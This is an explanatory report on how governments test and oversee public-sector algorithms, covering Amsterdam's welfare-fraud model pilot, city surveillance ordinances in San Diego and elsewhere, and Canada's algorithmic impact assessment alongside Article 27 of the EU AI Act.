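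In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The first version was biased against migrants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by investigative journalists, gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure, first version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
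|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it held that every group should bear an equal share of wrongful investigations. Its developers then changed how much weight the model gave to past cases from Western and non-Western applicants, and most of the gap disappeared. This widened the gap in the last row. When groups actually differ in how often their applications need investigating, closing one gap tends to widen another.

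The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They were biased too, but in the opposite direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

In 2023 Amsterdam ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The bias had returned, now against women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports suggests the threshold for a flag was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A low threshold could explain the extra flags, but not why the bias changed direction.

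The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It is hard to tell who is right because Lighthouse Reports relied on totals that the city calculated for it, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The accounts also conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. A trial that randomly assigned applications to the model or to a caseworker would have left less room for dispute.

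On either account, the city could not show that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, and the city council later agreed. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model.

The system might have treated applicants unfairly, but stopping it sent them back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured and had not corrected. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

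### How many cases does a trial need?

Small agencies will struggle to run trials like these, because improvements worth having are often small. Suppose that staff get 10% of cases wrong and an agency wants to know whether an algorithm would reduce this to 8%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, using the usual 5% significance level. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, the number of cases needed in each arm of the trial is approximately:

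*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With 0.10 and 0.08, the formula gives about 3,200 cases in each arm, or 6,400 in total. Because it divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall from 10% to 6% would take only about 720 in each arm. An agency that randomises families would need more cases than the formula gives, because siblings tend to have similar outcomes.

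Questions about fairness need far more. Take a minority group that makes up 4% of cases, about the share of Black children in the Colorado trial:

| What the agency wants to detect | Cases needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| Errors fall from 10% to 8% overall | 3,200 |
| Errors fall from 10% to 8% within the minority group | 80,000 |
| Errors fall from 10% to 8% for everyone else but stay at 10% for the minority group | 92,000 |

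Few counties will ever have that many cases. An agency could include extra cases from the minority group, or pool its results with other agencies that use the same tool. Otherwise it can detect only very large differences between groups.

A trial may find no statistically significant effect because it has too few cases to detect one. The interim Dane County data had about 945 cases in each arm. A trial of that size would usually miss a change of less than about four percentage points in an outcome that affects 27% of people. Griffin and colleagues, who had more data, write that the PSA "simply had no effect". A result that is not statistically significant can't establish that, though it can make a large effect unlikely.

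### What a trial leaves open

A good result may not last. The Colorado trial used a model trained on reports from 2010 to 2014, and both the families and the staff will change. Supervisors said at the end of the trial that their teams had not become too reliant on the scores, but that was their impression after only 17 months. An agency has to keep checking decisions after launch to find out whether the benefit persists.

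A result from one agency may also not apply to another. When the PSA and the Dane County judge disagreed, the PSA usually recommended the harsher option. In the 9,855-case Utah trial that Imai and colleagues analysed, the judges were usually harsher. They set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of cases when they hadn't seen the PSA and in 46.1% when they had. So the same tool may push one court towards more bail and another towards less. The Colorado county is richer and whiter than the country as a whole, investigates a smaller share of reports and makes its decisions in teams.

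The design of a trial can affect its result even within one court. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reused the Dane County data and added simulated judges to examine how a judge's exposure to the score could bias the estimate of the score's effect. A judge who sees a score in every case may come to use it differently from one who sees it in half of them.

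A trial also cannot settle whether the policy behind an algorithm is just. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, called for an end to Smart Check more than a year before the pilot. The council considered it disproportionate to process everyone's data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A more accurate model would not have answered that objection. A trial compares only the options an agency includes, and Amsterdam compared two ways of choosing whom to investigate. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

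## Should elected bodies and the public approve algorithms first?

A trial could not have settled whether Amsterdam ought to screen everyone who applies for welfare. Green's proposal would give the public a say in such questions. An agency would have to publish its report justifying an algorithm, and it could not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approved. Green suggests adapting two American procedures: a council vote for cities, and notice-and-comment rulemaking for state and federal agencies. He concedes that getting the public properly involved "remains an open challenge".

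### A vote by the city council

Green's model for cities is the Surveillance Technology Ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A department that wants a surveillance tool first gives the City Council reports on how it would use the tool, what effects it expects and what rules would apply. The reports are public, and councillors discuss them at an open meeting before approving or rejecting the proposal.

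Many cities have similar laws, often based on a model bill from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), according to HKS Spotlight. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, report that 25 jurisdictions had some version by 2021. A Lawfare review of these ordinances found that all of them require annual reports on how police use the technology, and all but one let the council or a separate body approve or reject new purchases.

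San Diego's version has more steps than Cambridge's. According to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026), it works like this for a police tool:

1. The police write a use policy and present it at community meetings for every district where they plan to use the tool.
2. They write an impact report that draws on the public's comments.
3. The Privacy Advisory Board, a volunteer panel of experts and residents, has 90 days to make recommendations.
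4. A council committee votes, and then the full council.
5. The police report every year on how they used the tool, and the council can change or withdraw its permission.

### Notice and comment

US federal agencies already follow a notice-and-comment procedure when they make or change a regulation. The agency announces its proposal, accepts comments from anyone, considers them when writing the final rule and explains how the rule responds to them. Courts often check whether the agency did respond. Green wants agencies to follow the same procedure for algorithms. Courts have struck down some tools that agencies adopted without notice and comment.

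Suppose a state agency wants to detect benefit fraud with software that averages wages over a quarter, as Michigan's did. If it had to publish the method for comment first, a legal-aid lawyer could point out that anyone who lost a job halfway through the quarter would wrongly appear to be committing fraud. The agency could still go ahead, but it would have to answer her objection, and a judge could overturn the rule if it didn't. This process would have exposed the flaw in Michigan's software before it falsely accused thousands of people.

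This is a weaker check than a council vote, because the agency that wants the algorithm also makes the final decision. The public gets a right to a reasoned answer but no veto. Green also does not say which updates to a model would require a new round of comments. A regulation stays the same until someone amends it, whereas an agency may retrain a model every few months. Requiring comments each time could discourage improvements, but without that requirement an agency could replace the model that people had commented on.

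### What happened in San Diego

Green describes Cambridge's procedure but not how the city council has used it. San Diego's record is fuller. In 2016 the city agreed to install streetlights with cameras, mainly to study traffic and parking. The police began using the footage in 2018 without telling the public, and the mayor had the system shut off in 2020 after an outcry. The council passed its surveillance ordinance in 2022 and gave departments a year to get their existing tools approved.

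That was far too little time for the city's more than 300 such tools. None had completed the process by July 2023, when the council unanimously moved the deadline to 2026 (Wray, 2023, *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*). By January 2024, the police had published reports on more than 70 tools and sent about two dozen to the board. The council had approved only a handful, and other departments were far behind the police (KPBS, 2024, *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law*).

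The mayor's office blamed the law. According to StateScoop, one of the mayor's advisers told the council that reviewing 300 tools in nine districts would take about 2,700 community meetings a year. That total requires a separate meeting in each district for each tool, but the police have typically held one central meeting and broadcast it to the other sites. The office's objection to the law's scope was stronger, since the list of tools included Google Maps and software for email newsletters.

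In January 2024 the council voted 6–2 to narrow the law. It exempted everyday office software, but also security cameras on city property and police databases, including one that US border officials can access. According to Courthouse News, it also exempted city staff working on federal task forces. A late amendment exempted software that the police use to analyse data the council has already approved or exempted. This may be the most important exemption for algorithms, because a council can approve a camera and never vote on the model that later analyses its footage.

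A new system of 500 streetlight cameras, this time with automated licence-plate readers, was among the first tools to go through the whole process. A plate reader logs every passing vehicle in a database that police can search. The City of San Diego's *Council committee advances SDPD's smart streetlight license plate recognition technology proposal* (2023) presents the consultation as thorough, reporting that the police spoke at nine community meetings and responded to more than 100 questions and requests for information. But all six advisory board members present voted to reject the proposal, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2023). A draft of the board's memo, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, says the board rejected it because the police had left out critical information the ordinance requires.

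The council approved the cameras anyway. Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) reports that the majority thought the city had followed its own rules. Most speakers at the meeting opposed the cameras. One of them, the computer scientist Lilly Irani, told councillors that "nobody is listening", according to the Times of San Diego.

| Date | Who voted | On what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
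| June 2023 | Privacy Advisory Board | Streetlight cameras with plate readers | Reject, 6–0 |
| August 2023 | City Council | The same proposal | Approve |
| December 2025 | City Council | All 54 police surveillance tools | Keep all, 5–3 |
| November 2026 | City Council | Plate readers | End, 7–0 |
| November 2026 | City Council | Streetlight cameras | End, 5–2 |
| November 2026 | City Council | Dozens of other police tools | Keep |

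### Did consulting the people affected change anything?

In San Diego it eventually did. Immigrants were among those most worried about the license plate readers. Flock Safety, which ran them, connects its customers' cameras to a national network, and many people feared that immigration officers could use the network to find them. Homayra Yusufi of PANA, a local group for immigrants and refugees, spoke of "the fear that it incited" in *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article that PANA republished.

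In October 2026 Stephen Whitburn, a councillor who had repeatedly voted for the readers, changed sides and gave this fear as his reason: "Families are afraid of being separated" (PANA, *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock*, 2026, republished from KPBS). His switch seems to have given opponents a bare majority on the nine-member council, but the mayor still supported the readers and could have vetoed the decision.

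In November, news broke that police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Two more councillors switched sides, giving opponents enough votes to override a veto, and the mayor promised not to issue one. By noon on the day after the vote, every officer except two administrators had lost access. The testimony mattered, but the programme ended only after three years and the scandal over the internal investigation.

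The police maintain that the tracking was within the authorised uses, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). If they are right, councillors had approved a policy allowing the tracking that later appalled them.

### Seattle, Oakland and Boston

Seattle's council unanimously approved six police technologies at one meeting in February 2023. South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle has ignored concerns over SPD use of surveillance technologies* (2023) reports complaints that the council had not taken up the recommendations of the city's own advisory group. After approval, the Seattle Office of Inspector General reviews police use every year, including data sharing and effects on civil liberties, and the city auditor covers other departments. Departments had carried out two of eight recommendations the auditor made in September 2025 by December, according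 to the Seattle Office of City Auditor's *Status Report on Implementation of City Auditor Recommendations as of December 2025*. The other six were still pending, but departments were not necessarily ignoring them, since only three months had passed.

Such checks can show how police interpret the approval they were given. According to PubliCola, a review of Seattle's Real Time Crime Center, where police watch live camera feeds, found that police interpreted one permitted purpose as covering "misdemeanors of all kinds".

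Oakland has one of the strongest of these laws. The council may approve a tool only after it considers the Privacy Advisory Commission's advice and finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil rights are protected. But the commission consists of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, and in 2021 its chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city over police failures to comply. He alleged that the police had refused to provide use policies for older tools and had produced no audits of their plate readers since 2018, according to a press report reposted by the blog Mesazona (2021).

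Miller (2026) reports in *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech* that Boston's police repeatedly acquired and used surveillance tools without the council permission that a 2021 ordinance requires. In September 2026, the police disclosed that they had monitored social media without approval. They also said that Flock had mistakenly opened Boston's license-plate data to police across the country during a pilot. Councillors have proposed stricter rules that would require police to tell the council within 30 days of using a new tool in an emergency.

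Even a full count of refusals would not show how well these laws work. A council that approves every proposal may not be scrutinizing them, or departments may have dropped the ones they expected it to reject. A human reviewer's override rate is ambiguous in the same way.

It is also unclear how far the record of these ordinances applies to algorithms that decide on benefits or bail. Most of the ordinances cover surveillance, and *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (2019) found that most US technology legislation failed to manage automated decision systems. Some newer laws are broader. In October 2026, Pflugerville, Texas, tightened its oversight of AI as well as surveillance tools, according to *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance* (Leh, 2026). But a model that flags a few hundred benefit claims might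 draw no public testimony, because it affects far fewer people than license plate readers, which record every driver in town, including those who vote and attend meetings.

### The case for a vote, and three objections

Green argues that agencies and companies often ignore the public unless it has real authority. He also expects that if agencies had to justify an algorithm, people would respond to a failure by asking whether the agency should have adopted the system, rather than whether an employee was careless. This happened in San Diego, where councillor Raul Campillo said that the tracking "calls the entire program into question". In Detroit, by contrast, the police chief was able to blame a wrongful arrest on sloppy investigators.

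One objection is that councillors lack the expertise to judge an algorithm. Few could tell from the Dane County bail trial whether the risk score was useless or the trial was too small to detect a benefit. An advisory body can help, and EFF, a digital-rights group, recommends one to inform councils about technology. But San Diego's council overruled its board, and a year later the board could not meet because the mayor had left too many seats empty, according to KPBS's *San Diego's surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled* (2024). A firmer rule would forbid a vote until the advisers had received the information they asked for. Some parts of the decision, though, don't require technical training. Whether a city should track its residents' cars is a political question, and elected members are at least answerable for it.

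Elected members may also approve a system that harms people with little political power. Pandey and Saxena describe a 2020 hearing on police face recognition in Detroit, where the activist Tawana Petty said the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councillor James Tate replied that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council renewed the contract. The council sided against many of the people the technology put at risk, even though Black residents are a majority in Detroit.

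Green adds approval to his other requirements, so a council could not approve a use that crosses a red line. This works only if the red line is in a law that the council cannot change. Courts can also help. Oakland's ordinance, for example, lets people sue over violations, according to NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*.

Consultation can also leave out the people with the most at stake. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to score families reported for child neglect or abuse, said it had held six meetings about the tool. Pandey and Saxena found that the county's records named caseworkers, service providers, foundations and a judge as stakeholders, but never listed families as participants. Some parents may have attended without being recorded, but a council reading those records would still learn almost nothing about what families thought.

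Approval can also become routine. Tamrat reported that San Diego's council spent nearly six hours on its 54 police tools in December 2025, an average of less than seven minutes each. Green would require approval only when the stakes are high enough, so a council would not have to vote on newsletter software. San Diego instead narrowed its law by type of tool, which exempted police databases as well as office software. Its annual vote has proved more useful because it let councillors withdraw a permission that most of them had supported five months earlier.

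## How does an algorithmic impact assessment work?

In an algorithmic impact assessment, a government agency describes the likely effects of an algorithm it plans to use and how it will limit any harm. San Diego's police wrote similar impact reports about their own plans for surveillance tools, and councillors voted on the tools partly on the basis of those reports. Canada has required federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment since its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, and the EU's AI Act will require a different kind.

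### Origins

The idea comes from environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, a federal agency planning a project that would significantly affect the environment must first write a detailed statement of the project's effects and the alternatives. A court can halt the project if the agency did not study the consequences properly. But an agency that has studied them may still go ahead, for example by building a dam that it predicts will destroy a fishery.

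Governments later applied the approach to personal data. A 2002 US law requires federal agencies to assess the effects on privacy before they buy or build many systems that hold information about identifiable people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a similar assessment when a use of data is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, proposed assessments for public agencies' algorithms. An agency would assess its own system, publish the result, invite public comments, let outside researchers examine the system, and give people a way to challenge a poor assessment. Canada's version includes the self-assessment and publication, but it does not require public comments, and the department picks the outside reviewers.

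### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's assessment is an online questionnaire that produces a score, which determines the safeguards a department must adopt. It covers simple rules written into software as well as machine learning. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also covers systems that only assist an official who makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the assessment by having someone rubber-stamp the output.

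The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to manage the risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
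| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation, such as audit trails and a way to appeal | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

Kaye, in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, learned from the team in charge that the Secretariat, which sets rules for the federal civil service, decides how many points a question carries by judging its importance relative to the others. The data questions carry more points than the impact questions, so a system could get the maximum for both impact and decision and still have only 60 of the 169 points, or 36%, which would put it in the second-lowest of the four levels. Such a system would probably score points elsewhere too, but its effects on people alone could not put it in a high level.

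The department answers the questions itself. The senior official in charge of the programme is responsible for the assessment, and the Secretariat recommends a team with a mix of expertise. Kaye reports that IT departments often ran the early assessments, although technical staff may know little about law or human rights. Departments can ask the Secretariat's team for help but don't have to.

Staff complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the result can still influence what they build. They complete it again before launch to check that it describes the system they built. The department publishes this final version on a government website in English and French. The department must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

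Published assessments can be detailed. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for an AI assistant meant to help clear a backlog of pay cases lists the department's answers and the points for each. An earlier version of the questionnaire had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, so raw scores from different years are not directly comparable.

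The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells staff who do not know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm, but it works against the purpose of the assessment for questions about risk, because an unknown risk gets the lowest score. A department that has never checked whether its system works worse for disabled people can receive a lower risk score than one that checked and found that it does. Green would instead count missing evidence against the agency.

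### From points to a level

Let *R* be the risk points and *M* the mitigation points. If *M* is below 80% of its maximum, the department's score is simply *R*. If *M* reaches 80%, the score is 0.85 × *R*. Dividing the score by 169 gives a percentage, which determines the level:

- Level I (little to no impact): up to 25%
- Level II (moderate): 26% to 50%
- Level III (high): 51% to 75%
- Level IV (very high): 76% and above

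Suppose a department wants to use software to decide applications for a benefit, and its answers give the system 90 of 169 possible risk points. That is 53%, which puts the system in Level III. To get the 15% reduction, the department needs at least 80% of the 77 possible mitigation points, or 62 points. The reduction lowers the system's score to 76.5, or 45%, which moves it to Level II.

| Risk points | Mitigation points | Score | Percentage | Level |
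|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 90 | 53% | III |
| 90 | 61 | 90 | 53% | III |
| 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II |
| 90 | 77 | 76.5 | 45% | II |

There is a reasonable case for some reduction, since a system with good records and an easy appeal is less dangerous than the same system without them. But the department gets the full reduction at 62 points and none below that. It can miss 15 points and still qualify, and consultations carry only 10, so it could get the full reduction without consulting anybody.

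The reduction changes the level only for systems near a boundary. If the benefit software had 100 or more risk points, it would stay above 50% even after the reduction. A system with the maximum of 169 points would fall to 85%, which is still Level IV.

### What each level requires

The duties for each level are in Appendix C of the directive. In the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposed revision, kept this division and added that staff can override the software at the lower levels. The questionnaire's instructions of May 2026 still tie the extent of human involvement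 to the level. These are the main duties in the proposed revision:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person | A person |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
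| Reasons given to someone refused a benefit | General explanation online | Individual explanation | Individual explanation | Individual explanation |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, who runs the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

In the example, a single mitigation point determines whether a person has to make the final decision on each application. At Level II, the software could refuse applicants by itself, but they would still get individual reasons, and an outside expert would still have reviewed the system.

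At Levels III and IV, Canada's institutional safeguard still relies on individual human review. Neither the current text nor the revision requires departments to show that their reviewers catch errors. But the revision would make departments record complaints and overrides and use them to find problems, which could expose a systemic error.

No score leads to a ban, but a Level IV system needs permission from outside the department that wants it. Below that level, the department's own officials give final approval, and they lack a clear standard for judging the system. Departments must test for bias, but Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told Canadian MPs that people had looked for the standard their systems needed to meet and that it "wasn't developed" (openparliament.ca).

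A system at the lowest impact level faces very few requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps prioritise claims gives a score of 30, which put the model in Level I under an earlier version of the directive. The department did not have to get an outside review, notify the public or involve a person directly in decisions.

### Outside review

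At Level II and above, someone outside the project checks the department's answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers should have at least five years' relevant experience, or a mix of education and experience that the department accepts. They first compare the questionnaire with the evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has resolved it. Then they examine the data, the model, fairness, privacy and the department's plans for managing risk.

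The department selects the reviewers and may pay them. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends experts from outside the department, but the department judges whether a conflict matters. It can also reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. It must publish the report or a plain-language summary before launch, so readers can see at least some of the reviewers' findings.

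A department that understates a system's risks enough to get the lowest rating, Level I, also avoids the reviewers who would have checked its answers. The Secretariat can ask for evidence, and outsiders can spot doubtful answers in the published assessment, but no expert has to check the answers before the system launches.

### Article 27 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's version, the fundamental rights impact assessment, is set out in Article 27 of the AI Act. The article does not apply yet, and it covers only some deployers of high-risk AI systems. As adopted in 2024, it covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It exempts systems used in critical infrastructure. A city that screens welfare applications with a model like Amsterdam's would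 normally have to do an assessment, but an ordinary company that uses AI to sift job applicants would not.

Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they could suffer;
- how it will carry out human oversight;
- what it will do if the harms occur.

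The last item includes internal governance and a way for people to complain, which the law firm DLA Piper sees as a link to the data protection assessments that many organisations already do. A deployer can build on an existing data protection assessment. In similar cases, it can also rely on an earlier impact assessment or one by the system's provider. It must update the information when something relevant changes.

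The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. Public authorities also enter a summary in an EU database, except for policing and migration systems. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for the regulator's approval, publish the full assessment or hire an outside reviewer. The Act's preamble encourages deployers to involve the people affected where appropriate, but Article 27 does not require this. The deployer must describe its human oversight but does not have to test it.

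The Article 27 assessment produces no score, so a deployer can't avoid a duty by earning one more point. But the article doesn't impose stricter duties when the assessment reveals a serious risk.

### Scores, written analysis and outside checks

Every department answers the same questions in Canada's questionnaire, so people can compare systems and the government can attach duties to the result. However, the questionnaire is poor at finding risks that nobody thought to ask about. A written analysis, such as the one in Article 27, can cover unexpected risks, but the agency can omit an awkward risk. An outside reviewer can challenge either kind of assessment if the agency hands over enough evidence.

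For systems at Level II and above, Canada also requires a written Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines effects by sex, age, disability, race and other characteristics. Immigration lawyers had asked for these analyses with little success until the immigration department published one for a tool that sorts young people's applications to work in Canada. Kaye reports that this analysis helped the lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the department categorises applicants.

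Michigan's wage-averaging software would probably have fallen outside Article 27, because the Act does not count software as AI if it only carries out rules written by people. Canada's questionnaire would have covered it and might have put it in Level III, where a person makes the final decision. But that would not have removed the fault, because Michigan's investigators used the same averaging. An open-ended analysis might have exposed the fault, as public comments could have.

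An outside reviewer could have obtained the weekly pay for a few dozen old claims from employers and compared it with the software's figures. Canada's guide would allow such a check but does not require reviewers to reproduce a system's results.

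## Do impact assessments constrain agencies or become paperwork?

An impact assessment might have led Michigan's unemployment agency to drop wage averaging before it accused anyone. Or the agency might have kept averaging but explained why in writing, and an accused worker's lawyer could have used that explanation.

Selbst (2021) describes the two main aims of an impact assessment in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. The first is to make the people who build a system think methodically about its effects while it is still easy to change. The second is to document what they decided and why, so that outsiders can hold them to account and lawmakers can write better rules. Selbst thinks assessments are most useful when a system's effects are hard to measure, the people able to measure them have little reason to, and the public can't find out any other way.

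An assessment can fail at the first aim and still achieve the second. Selbst gives the example of an employer using a model to pick good job applicants. Someone has to choose what the model will predict, such as sales, length of service or performance reviews, and each choice may favour different groups. If a rejected applicant sues for discrimination, the court may need to know whether the employer tested a fairer alternative. The employer may have no record of this unless it was required to keep one. A required assessment would leave evidence for the court even if the employer learned nothing from it.

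### How a duty becomes routine

Selbst expects the first aim to succeed only in organisations that care about the harm itself, not in those that merely want to comply. He draws on work by the sociologist Lauren Edelman on how American employers responded to discrimination law. The law gave employers a vague duty, and they responded by creating diversity offices and training courses. Compliance staff then began to discuss the duty in terms that managers already used, such as lawsuit risk or the commercial benefits of a diverse workforce. Eventually, without anyone needing to act in bad faith, judges accepted the offices and courses as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, whether or not it discriminated less.

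Scholars use the term legal managerialism for the way organizations reinterpret their legal duties to suit their own goals. Selbst writes mainly about companies and says that assessments by public agencies need a separate discussion, but he notes that agencies also reinterpret their duties to suit their main mission. For example, a benefits department under pressure to clear a backlog might treat an assessment as one more form to complete before launching a system.

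His remedy is for the law to set some minimum results, because a vague duty is easier to reinterpret than a precise one. A law might, for instance, set a maximum gap between groups in wrongful refusals. Canada required testing for bias without setting such a standard. But when rules are precise, organisations may do only what the rules require. Selbst points out that some companies do more than the law requires. Pulp mills, for example, have spent heavily on reducing smells when no law obliged them to. He hopes that if leading technology companies take assessments seriously, others will copy them.

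### Who decides what counts as an impact?

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, see a problem in the word "impact". A harm happens to a person, while an impact is what assessors have agreed to measure in its place. Before a company builds a factory, for example, assessors might estimate how much it will pollute a river. The harm might be that a child drinks the water and later struggles at school. To connect the two, an assessor would need a chemist, a doctor and a child psychologist. Without them, the assessment could estimate the pollution accurately but would still leave out the harm to the child.

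Metcalf and colleagues discuss a report that Facebook commissioned in 2018 on its role in Myanmar, where violence had driven about 650,000 Rohingya people into Bangladesh. The consultants organised their report around internationally recognised human rights and found that Facebook had affected rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. They mentioned genocide twice, but not the refugee crisis. Although they assessed a company's effect on human rights after the event, rather than an algorithm before launch, their report shows that assessors can follow an accepted method faithfully and still leave out the worst of what happened.

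Whoever chooses an impact assessment's categories also decides which harms an agency has to explain. Metcalf and colleagues argue that accountability requires someone with the power to question the agency's account and demand changes. In American privacy assessments, the agency assesses its own system and then declares the assessment adequate. In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat writes the questionnaire, but the department answers it and, below Level IV, approves its own system.

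This is a reason to choose measures carefully rather than abandon them, since the bias in DWP's model showed up only in a count of referrals by age.

### How many assessments has Canada published?

About three years after Canada's directive took effect, three members of the Secretariat's staff reported that departments had published only five assessments (Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*). They said the number was low because the directive covered only systems that departments had developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and because the pandemic had diverted staff to other work. They also thought many departments might not have known about the directive or which systems it covered.

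The first two reasons are reasonable excuses, but the third suggests that departments were launching systems without the required assessments. Selbst also questions how often departments completed the assessment when they should have. He cites a 2021 newspaper report in which the privacy commissioner said that the Department of National Defence had skirted federal rules when using AI.

Researchers writing in The Conversation reported that the number of published assessments had risen to 18 by spring 2024. They had also compiled a list of 303 uses of AI by government agencies in Canada. In November 2025, the federal government released its own AI register. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, counted 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies.

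| What people counted | When | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Published impact assessments | About 2022 | 5 |
| Published impact assessments | Spring 2024 | 18 |
| Uses of AI on the researchers' list | Spring 2024 | 303 |
| Systems in the federal AI register | November 2025 | 409 |

Dividing 18 by 409 gives about 4%, which is not a reliable estimate of the share of systems that departments assessed, because the two counts are more than a year apart and cover different things. The directive applies only to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, so a tool that summarises meetings for staff could be in the register without needing an assessment. The register also includes projects still in development, for which the department may not yet have to publish anything. Older systems are exempt unless a department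 has changed them significantly. The researchers' list of 303 is no better for this calculation, because it covers government agencies in Canada generally and the directive binds only federal departments.

Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems in the register were for internal use. If the directive covered all of the others and nothing else, departments would have to complete about 57 assessments. The true number could be lower, since a public chatbot might not support any decision about a person's rights. It could also be higher, because a tool that only staff use can still help them decide applications from the public, and the directive now covers some decisions about employees.

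Readers could settle this from the register if each entry stated whether the directive applied and linked to the assessment. Das and colleagues describe fields for a system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results, but none for whether the directive applied or for a link to the assessment. They also found that departments seldom described what judgement staff exercise, what training staff need or how staff handle uncertain results, so a reader may not be able to tell how much a tool influences a decision.

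### Gaps the government found itself

The staff review found weaknesses in the directive that mattered more than the low count. The directive did not say when departments had to get their outside review or require them to publish anything about the result, so a department could have launched a system before the review and kept the reviewers' criticisms private. It was also unclear about when to publish the assessment, so a department could have waited until long after launch.

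Late publication might not affect Selbst's first aim, since a team can learn from an assessment nobody else has read. It undermines the second, because people may already have lost benefits or visas by the time outsiders see the record. The Canadian government later closed both gaps by requiring publication before launch, according to its *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The amendments also extended the directive to internal services such as hiring. The staff review had recommended this after media reports that the government was using automated tools to shortlist candidates for executive jobs.

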